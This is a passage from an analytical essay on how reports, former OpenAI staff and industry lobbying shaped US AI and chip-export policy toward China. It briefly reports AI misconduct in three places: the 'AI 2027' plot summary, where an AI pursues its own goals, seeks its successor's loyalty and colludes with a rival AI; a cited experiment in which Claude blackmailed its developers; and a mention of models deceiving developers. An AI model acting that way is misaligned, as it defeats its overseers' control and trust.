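Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had been pushing for action for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Rubio and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, also wanted a tougher line than Lutnick did. Much of the argument was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The United States suspects it of diverting some of them to China. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illicit exports.

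The best candidate for a report that changed the president's mind is a secret intelligence memo, overseen by Rubio, that Trump and several officials, including Lutnick, received in May 2026. It covered Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed officials, reports that Trump approved action against diversion that month, again in August and again on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled each time. If this is right, the memo may well have changed the president's mind without changing policy for six months. Most studies of influence stop when the decision-maker agrees, so they would have missed this delay.

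*Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that in the Situation Room on 5 November, Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The officials then went to the Oval Office, where Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent. Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* retells the scene and reports that Trump ended by saying, "Let's get it done". No outside expert on chips appears in any of these accounts. They come mostly from Lutnick's opponents, and the Commerce Department denies that the exchange between the two secretaries took place.

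The scandal then became public, and Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang and resigned on 12 November. This removed the industry's most effective advocate four days before the rule came out and made Lutnick's delays embarrassing. The day after the resignation, Bessent said on television that "Commerce has the pen", a rare public rebuke of a cabinet colleague (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Three days later, Trump was still telling reporters that there were two views and that neither was wrong.

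The scandal can explain the rule's timing better than its contents. Eleven days was too little time to conceive and write 132 pages on aggregate processing performance, and officials could have responded to Megaspeed alone with a single line on the Entity List. They had a proposal ready because specialists and members of Congress had been discussing the gap for years, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Trump's two earlier approvals had produced nothing, so without the scandal the rule would probably have come out later, or not before the summit. The summit may also have helped, since the Los Angeles Times describes the rule as strengthening Bessent's position in talks with the Chinese. A dated early draft would show how much of the rule existed before November.

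Bessent's victory advanced only part of the think tanks' position. A year earlier, during trade talks with China, he had announced the suspension of a rule that extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, as K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) records. On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restriction. Tencent could therefore keep its approval to import 150,000 H200s, while a data centre in Malaysia needed a licence to rent Tencent the equivalent of 751 H200s.

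## Reports by former OpenAI staff and their readers in Washington

Former OpenAI researchers wrote some of the most widely read documents about the AI race, without holding government posts or being commissioned to write them. Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025, and Kokotajlo's group followed it with "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. At least one of these documents reached the vice president, but it is much harder to find a decision that any of them changed.

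### What a former insider knows

An official who can't judge a forecast about AI may judge the forecaster instead, and former OpenAI researchers seem credible. They have worked with unreleased models and heard what the people building them expect. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo also seemed to have given up money to speak freely. Both refused to sign departure agreements that would have stopped them criticising the company, even though refusing could have cost them their shares. Aschenbrenner put his loss at close to a million dollars, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), an essay on a personal website that checks his forecasts. Kokotajlo said he had risked most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the condition.

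Inside knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Kokotajlo left the same month, so he had been outside the company for more than two years when "AI 2040" appeared. Former staff also can't publish company secrets, so readers rarely learn what an author's access contributed. Aschenbrenner's access may not have contributed much. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, asked about a claim that Aschenbrenner had once revealed how many chips OpenAI owned. His representative denied it and said he discusses trends like those in the essay "based on public information and industry trends". An AI governance specialist told Goldman that the essay wrote up what was already common wisdom inside the laboratories. That makes it a fair guide to what researchers believed in 2024, but its agreement with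 them isn't independent evidence that they were right.

The people who leave and write aren't a random sample either. A researcher who expects AGI by 2027 has more reason to write 165 pages about it than a colleague who expects slower progress. SE Gyges, a pseudonymous critic whose exchange with a defender of "AI 2027" appears in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, adds that someone who leaves a company over safety disagrees with it about one serious matter but may still share its other assumptions about AI.

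Aschenbrenner's interests are hard to separate from his beliefs, because his fund stood to gain if investors believed the essay. He says OpenAI dismissed him over a memo about its poor security. OpenAI cited a leak of internal information and said his security concerns had played no part, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Both men also write scenes set on specific dates, which people remember better than probabilities. But every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. If a plot has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about a 33 per cent chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", acknowledges this in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, where he gives a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent that AI systems would have the particular kind of goals the scenario describes.

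### "Situational Awareness": from computing growth to a government project

Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that each grew roughly threefold a year, so together they multiplied effective compute by about ten annually. Five years of growth at that rate after GPT-4 finished training in 2022 would multiply effective compute by 100,000 by the end of 2027, about the same increase as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected a comparable jump in ability, helped by what he called "unhobbling", such as teaching models to reason step by step and use tools.

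He thought a jump that large would give AI systems the skills of an AI researcher, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Companies could then run enormous numbers of automated researchers, fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and soon reach superintelligence.

The growth in computing is the best-supported part of this chain. The claim that the same increase in computing will produce the same increase in ability is an extrapolation from a handful of models. A review in Lawfare two months after publication objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The last step, from automated research to superintelligence, has no precedent.

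In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Coalition forces had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress became very fast. He also thought the leader might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, a claim James Fearon disputes.

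He argued that China could compete by building faster and stealing American technology. In a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. Its factories could make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered expensive but good enough. American companies had better algorithms, and he thought this advantage might soon be equivalent to having ten times as much computing power. But he judged their security so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms, or even a finished model.

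Aschenbrenner described what would happen if the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He didn't claim that China was already racing, and he admitted that he did not know the party's intentions. He used the winner-takes-all argument from the two-player example, which favours racing even if China seems likely to hold back. For the same reason, he called hopes of a safety treaty "fanciful", since governments that took the danger seriously enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it.

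His inside knowledge is also least useful here. He learned about American algorithms and security in a year at OpenAI, but the job gave him no special insight into Chinese industry or politics.

In *The Project*, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He called this a forecast more than a recommendation, though he argued that it was the only sane option. He wrote that private companies couldn't keep Chinese spies out and that no chief executive should command something that powerful. He didn't think the government had to own the laboratories, which might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

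His account of the atomic bomb suggests that a written warning may achieve little by itself, even when it reaches the right reader. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. Officials formed a committee, and after months of waiting Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research. In 1941 the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full effort began only that December, about two years after the letter.

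### Who read it

Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed "Situational Awareness" around and that Aschenbrenner has private discussions with policymakers, but she doesn't name them. The only political reader she names is Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who held no office and praised the essay on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman he had the sense that "some general or national security person" would read the essay and demand action, but no one in her article identifies a general who did.

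*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report by the Harris brothers of Gladstone AI, is better evidence. It credits Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but also says in the same passage that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. Soon after the manifesto came out, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful "synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations". An official could therefore have heard the same views from almost any AI executive.

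On this evidence, some officials had read "Situational Awareness", and at least one report written for policymakers had cited it. The USCC's call for an AGI programme came closest to adopting one of the essay's proposals, but the commission had other likely sources for the idea. Congress didn't adopt the programme, so the essay could not have been decisive even if the commissioners had copied the idea from it.

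### Which of Aschenbrenner's forecasts held

Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 2026. The table adds what has happened since.

| Forecast of June 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models will improve by thinking for longer before they answer | Held. OpenAI released its first such model three months later |
| A graduate-level science test will "fall in the next generation or two" of models | Held. The best score rose from about 60 to 94 per cent |
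| Electricity will limit American data centres more than chips will | Largely held. Waits for large gas turbines reached six years |
| A frightening demonstration, perhaps AI hacking critical systems, will wake Washington | Partly held. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack led to talks and new precautions |
| Laboratories merge and Congress spends trillions by 2027 or 2028 | No sign of it yet |
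| Democracies form a coalition and keep the data centres at home | Largely failed. Trump approved large chip exports to the Gulf |

Dubach also finds that Aschenbrenner expected export controls to tighten, but they loosened instead. That was true until November 2026, when the remote-access rule tightened one part of them. Dubach thinks the essay's optimism about alignment has held up even less well, because in later experiments models deceived their developers.

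The pattern is clear enough to be useful to a reader in Washington. Aschenbrenner was good at predicting technology and poor at predicting governments. Even his technical successes need some discount, since anyone who followed the chip industry closely could have made several of them. Kokotajlo's record looks similar. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treats its accuracy as a reason to trust the later scenario. One of its misses was political: he expected American chip controls in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote "AI 2027", so he isn't a neutral judge.)

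### The plot of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain speeds up its research by using each generation of its AI systems to help build the next. China falls behind because it has fewer chips, so its government pools the country's best researchers and computing power.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft reduces a comfortable American lead to a narrow one, and after that neither OpenBrain nor the White House wants to slow down. Later that year OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has developed goals of its own. Its human overseers find signs that it is trying to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to them. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to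 keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee keeps going because China is close behind. Agent-5 wins everyone's trust and reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and eventually the AI systems wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent system that people can check. The president uses emergency powers to move computing capacity from OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain, which keeps the United States ahead. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world.

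In a footnote to AI 2027, the authors wrote that they were not mixing prediction with recommendation and hoped that none of it would happen. Still, the slowdown ending works only because the United States has enough of a lead over China in computing power to lose some time and stay ahead. The story illustrates Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead. A reader could conclude that AI companies must be ready to stop, or that America must stay far enough ahead of China to be able to stop, and the plot supports both.

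### What Vance said

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). About a week later he published one with Vance. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

Vance didn't give the title. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that he "appeared to reference" the scenario. Other writers say flatly that he read it, and they are probably right, given the date and the guest. His claim is more believable because he had little to gain by saying he had read a story about human extinction. Douthat didn't ask what Vance had learned from it.

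Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance answered. "That's a good question." He said part of the difficulty was the arms race, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Elsewhere in the interview he played down the danger to jobs and worried more about what chatbots do to young people. He also thought the Catholic Church was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI.

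SE Gyges considers this proof that "AI 2027" failed. If the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it instead left the vice president thinking about how a pause would help China. Gyges blames the writing, which Scott Alexander reworked to make it more entertaining, and argues that the thriller about Chinese spies overwhelms the material on safety. In the story, Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might be aligned, so making AI safe and making America win become the same task.

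A reader defending "AI 2027" in the same discussion called this uncharitable. The reader argued that officials had talked about beating China for a decade before Kokotajlo wrote anything, and had usually thought of AI as one more technology to lead in, like drones. The reader therefore considered it an immensely positive result for a single piece of writing that a vice president didn't immediately reject a pause. One reply was that presenting a choice between pausing and beating China is a trap, because policymakers will choose beating China every time.

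The defender is right that the scenario didn't give Vance his concern about China. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology. His "I don't know" to Douthat was more open than that speech. But Douthat had asked about an AI out of control, which nobody had asked him about in Paris, and a politician may say he doesn't know to avoid committing himself. The answer is at most weak evidence that the scenario changed his thinking, and nothing in the interview supports a grade above "read".

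### What Vance and the White House did next

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's statement that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". At the launch event, Vance argued that America's own leaders would be to blame if American rules let China catch up. He doesn't appear to have proposed a pause or a slowdown since.

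Trump had ordered the plan in January and the public had commented by mid-March, before "AI 2027" came out, so it would be wrong to attribute the plan to the scenario either. The plan's research programme on controlling AI overlaps with Kokotajlo's concerns, but many other people had asked for such a programme.

The administration became more cautious in 2026, when it had a specific model, Mythos, to worry about. In April, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, arranged to meet Dario Amodei to ask about it, according to Fortune (2026). Trump later signed an order setting up a voluntary review process for AI models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*. Officials who had read about AI hackers in a fictional scenario may have recognised a real one sooner. An email or memo from that April comparing Mythos with the scenario would be good evidence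 of this, but none has become public.

### The dates move

"AI 2027" presents 2027 as the most likely year for AI to take over coding completely, though some of its authors expected this to happen later. The most likely year can come well before the year by which the event is more likely than not. In an invented example, the chance is 5 per cent before 2027, 15 per cent in 2027, and 12, 10 and 8 per cent in the next three years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50 per cent only at the end of 2030. Most readers will remember only the year in the title.

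Within months of publication, Kokotajlo was giving even odds for the end of 2028. A later update moved autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and superintelligence to around 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Some early forecasts were also slightly too fast. In the scenario, AI agents scored 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best reported result that June was about 75 per cent.

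Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had called the AI 2027 scenario fiction from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he writes that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser on AI, was furious about the postponement and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also says the United States had built its whole AI policy around the idea that AGI was imminent.

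That can't be right about chips, because an administration that expected AGI in 2027 would hardly have let Nvidia resume sales to China in July 2025. Krishnan's anger also doesn't look like a believer's disappointment, since he had publicly dismissed the idea of imminent AGI before Marcus wrote. It is better evidence that opponents of the safety movement could use the new dates against the movement.

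Publishing a revision is good practice, and other forecasters will probably trust Kokotajlo more for it, but an official who has repeated the original date in meetings may not. The damage was also badly timed, because Mythos Preview appeared a few months after the revision and made fast progress look more likely again. Marcus can't yet claim to have won the argument, since 2027 hasn't begun. Krishnan will have been out of the White House for six months when it does. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that he would leave at the end of June, without giving a reason.

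### "AI 2040" asks for a slowdown

In "AI 2040: Plan A", Kokotajlo's group, the non-profit AI Futures Project, finally said what governments should do: the United States and China should agree to a "verified slowdown" and ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox write that the plan would also spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, companies would have to be transparent about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

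The plan depends on a kind of agreement that Aschenbrenner had ruled out because he thought either country could break out of it too easily and would fear that the other was about to. The AI Futures Project proposes to solve this through verification, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and able to see what the others are doing. *FP! Week In Review #41*, an issue of the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, called the premise of a deal between Washington and Beijing absurd. That was too strong even then, since Trump and Xi had already discussed AI guardrails in May, though discussing guardrails is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

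Other critics think the group's earlier work made such a deal harder to reach. A speaker on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said that "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness" both "hyperstition" the race, meaning they help create it by describing it. Richard Hanania had raised this worry in 2024 in the title of his review, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. The worry is reasonable, but there are few signs that American essays have influenced China's plans or spending.

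Axios quoted no official on "AI 2040", and no public response from the White House has come to light. Trump signed the voluntary review order before the plan came out, so the order can't be a response to it. The American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on AI risks two months after the plan came out, but the talks behind it were already under way, and the announcement included nothing about verification. When Trump refused that month to put "on brakes", he rejected the plan's main idea, whether or not he had heard of the plan. Kokotajlo seems to have expected this. He told Axios it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen."

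### Hearings, bills and former staff as witnesses

Some members of Congress were already asking about AGI in the summer of 2025. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on China that June, less than three months after "AI 2027" came out, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about the automation of AI research, which the scenario depends on. Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Krishnamoorthi illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix*, according to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Babby, 2025).

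The timing fits, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, which quotes the hearing at length, doesn't connect any of the questions to a report. It reports that another member, Neal Dunn, brought up a recent experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model had blackmailed its developers. That experiment, or the hearing's own witnesses, could explain the new interest just as well. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He was speaking to Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, not at a laboratory. Without a citation, neither scenario can be graded even as "read" by these members.

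Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who had by then co-founded Anthropic, did testify that day. Other former OpenAI staff have advised the government while working for it. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. If such people change policy, they do so through their jobs rather than their essays, as Haas would expect.

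The most useful testimony from former laboratory staff was about security at OpenAI, a narrower subject than the race. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked on safety at the company, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders was describing what he had seen, whereas Aschenbrenner could only guess at what China would do with a stolen model. That June, Saunders and Kokotajlo had signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish employees who reveal dangers.

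In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI employees who report risks at their companies. Grassley pointed to the restrictive agreements that AI companies had asked departing staff to sign. Senators knew about OpenAI's agreements because former employees had refused to sign them or had spoken to journalists. Without those employees, the bill would probably have come later or not at all. It includes the employees' proposal, but Congress has not yet decided whether to pass it.

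## Industry lobbying that uses the race with China

AI companies have lobbyists, advertising budgets and chief executives whose calls the president takes. Many critics think this access and money decide American AI policy, and that the race with China is only the justification. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours military restraint, says the industry has "weaponized" the race to avoid regulation.

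If the critics are right that access to officials is what counts, reports hardly matter, even when policy matches them. This explanation can be partly tested, because the same argument about China should then succeed with officials who are close to the companies and fail with those who aren't.

Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter rules for business, reports in *Generative Influence* (2026) that AI lobbying grew by 265 per cent over three years. Software and services companies had the most lobbyists working on AI in 2025, with 1,448 for 200 clients, but these were only 30 per cent of the total. The other 3,400 or so worked for clients in almost every other industry, and many of those clients presumably wanted different things.

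### "When the Chips are Down"

*When the Chips are Down*, a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim in the Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs, is the fullest attempt to document the critics' explanation. It traces how technology companies have used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote Transformer's history of the argument, which is largely based on the paper and runs from China's 2017 plan to the lobbying before the 2026 midterms. The history compares what executives said in public with what their companies wanted at the time, and lists the jobs, investments and donations that connect the companies with officials.

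Many officials in Trump's second term have had ties to AI companies or their investors. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters as a USCC commissioner that China was racing towards AGI, is an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and now a senior State Department official. His career, like Eric Schmidt's, shows how hard it can be to separate a report's influence from a company's. If a commission that includes industry insiders recommends what their companies want, its report may itself be part of the lobbying.

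The race argument supported both Biden's chip controls and Trump's export drive, so it can't explain why a government chose one policy over the other.

The evidence that lobbying caused the decisions is weaker. Examples of companies invoking China can show that they did so often, but not how often it worked. Measuring that would also require cases where they invoked China and lost, and cases where they got their way without mentioning it. Donations are also weak evidence. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised $239 million, so the gifts can't explain why one of these companies did better than another.

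University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a peer-reviewed study of the industry's tactics in general, including "narrative capture". One of the study's authors says the team can't show that companies' attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence, though the first "seems to hint at" the second.

Transcripts show a little more, because they record who spoke first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses connected unrestricted AI development with American values, and several senators then did the same. That order is consistent with the senators learning the theme from the companies. But by 2023 senators had been hearing about Chinese AI for six years, so they may have been agreeing with a point they already knew.

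### Do executives believe what they say?

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. Those groups could do this without lying, because people whose business gains from a belief have little reason to check it, and outsiders without their information can't easily correct them. Transformer's history also acknowledges that some advocates of the race are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

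Executives' behaviour over time is better evidence of what they believe than how sincere they seem, but it is still ambiguous. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. Two years later he warned senators about Chinese competitors. After China kept Facebook out, he may have changed what he said without changing what he believed, or the Chinese government's AI plan may have changed his mind.

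Companies also disagree about what the race requires. At the same Washington event in September 2025, Amodei and Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip maker AMD, each took a position that suited their company. Su responded to Amodei's criticism of chip sales by accepting controls on the most advanced chips, according to Axios, but she saw an opportunity to spread AI systems "based on American technology" around the world.

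This supports the critics' suspicion about motives but weakens their explanation of policy. The industry can't decide chip policy if its two halves want opposite things. Someone in government still has to choose, and their beliefs about China, wherever they came from, can affect the choice.

### What companies asked for and what they got

In the earliest case, in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI didn't get the money, and its first outside investment on that scale was $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI was a small non-profit with no product in 2017, which would have been reason enough to refuse,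 but the official's remark suggests that someone also checked the claim about China and found no evidence for it.

Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He argued that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed, as it had failed to do for decades before. Facebook would have preferred that to a strict law. Members couldn't agree on whether a federal law should override state laws or whether individuals should be able to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which didn't need a new law to act, fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

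AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the same argument through later campaigns against a federal privacy law and the antitrust bills of 2022, which never reached a floor vote in either chamber. Congress passes no laws on most subjects in most years, so a company that lobbies against a new law will usually seem influential, whether or not its lobbying had any effect.

Defence suppliers used the race with China to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI or our adversaries" do. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won army contracts worth up to $10 billion, though the army has not promised to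 spend that much. The companies got roughly what they wanted, but the NSCAI had asked for a fivefold rise, and military officials had their own reasons to buy. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, was urging technology companies to work with the Pentagon as early as 2019.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

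The website therefore failed to persuade the people it was aimed at. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and he pointed out that most of the leading AI companies were in California. He didn't mention China. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from the state. Newsom's national ambitions and the large amount of state tax the industry pays gave him enough reason to veto the bill without considering competition with China.

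The industry was divided on this bill too. Anthropic concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lobbying probably changed what California required, but the argument about China seems to have been one of its least effective parts.

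### OpenAI's submission and the fight over state laws

OpenAI sent the White House its comments on the planned AI Action Plan in March 2025. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal, including those on data centres, government use of AI and copyright. The plan, released in July, recommended faster permits and more government adoption of AI. It left out copyright, though Trump said at the launch that companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learned from.

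Building data centres was already Trump's policy when OpenAI submitted its comments. He had announced the Stargate project on his second day in office, with Altman beside him. Thousands of others also sent comments. OpenAI's copyright request was the least successful of its requests. It is a better test of the company's influence because it was less clearly part of Trump's programme and had determined opponents in publishing and film.

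In 2025 several large AI companies supported a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Republicans put into a budget bill. At a hearing that May, as quoted by Abiri, Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Cantwell then helped defeat the moratorium, which the Senate removed from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

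Nearly the whole Senate rejected a policy that advocates had presented as necessary to beat China, while a president surrounded by the industry's allies adopted a version of it. The critics' explanation predicts this outcome. The Senate vote contradicts what the China specialist Samm Sacks calls an "open secret in DC", that one can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Senators had other interests to protect, including child safety laws in their own states and the incomes of country musicians in Tennessee.

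### Super PACs and paid influencers

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. It had already funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook ads about the race. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI rules.

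WIRED reported in 2026 that a campaign with ties to Leading the Future was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A campaign like this targets voters who aren't yet convinced. Persuading them will probably be hard, since most respondents in the polls who had to choose between stricter rules and beating China preferred stricter rules.

No one can yet trace a government decision to this money. Even when a candidate favoured by the super PACs wins, voters will have had many other reasons for their choice. Super PACs may have more effect on politicians they never attack, because a legislator who sees that they have raised $100 million may quietly drop a bill. Researchers using process tracing would find little sign of that, so the lack of evidence so far is only weak evidence that the spending doesn't work.

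### The order Trump didn't sign

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing powerful AI models at a ceremony with technology executives, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. This episode is the best-documented case of lobbying that used the race argument, although most of the documentation comes from unnamed officials.

The order was a response to Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that an early version would have compelled companies to share advanced models with the government before release. Officials from several departments then negotiated for weeks and made the sharing voluntary. Companies could give security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before release so the agencies could look for dangerous abilities and prepare defences. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*,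 which relays the Washington Post's reporting, quotes a clause that ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the voluntary system. Other companies wanted the 90 days cut to 14. According to Semafor, OpenAI was also seeking state-level regulation at the time, with the White House's permission. OpenAI's position differed greatly from that of its president's super PAC.

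Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings. Kratsios and two other officials went through the draft with him, and he indicated he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Late on Wednesday he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the White House staff.

He argued that companies would feel obliged to wait for the government's approval whatever the order said, that the reviews could delay even small updates, and that a future administration could make them compulsory. He also warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Officials answered that minor updates weren't covered and that a future president could write a new order anyway. The second answer is a good one, though testing is easier to make compulsory once an office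 exists to do it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had given the fear of compulsory reviews some basis the week before, when he suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

People on both sides of the argument cited China. Mint reports that some officials did so in arguing for a structured review, and Engadget reports that supporters feared hostile states could use models like Mythos against the United States.

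### Who talked him out of it?

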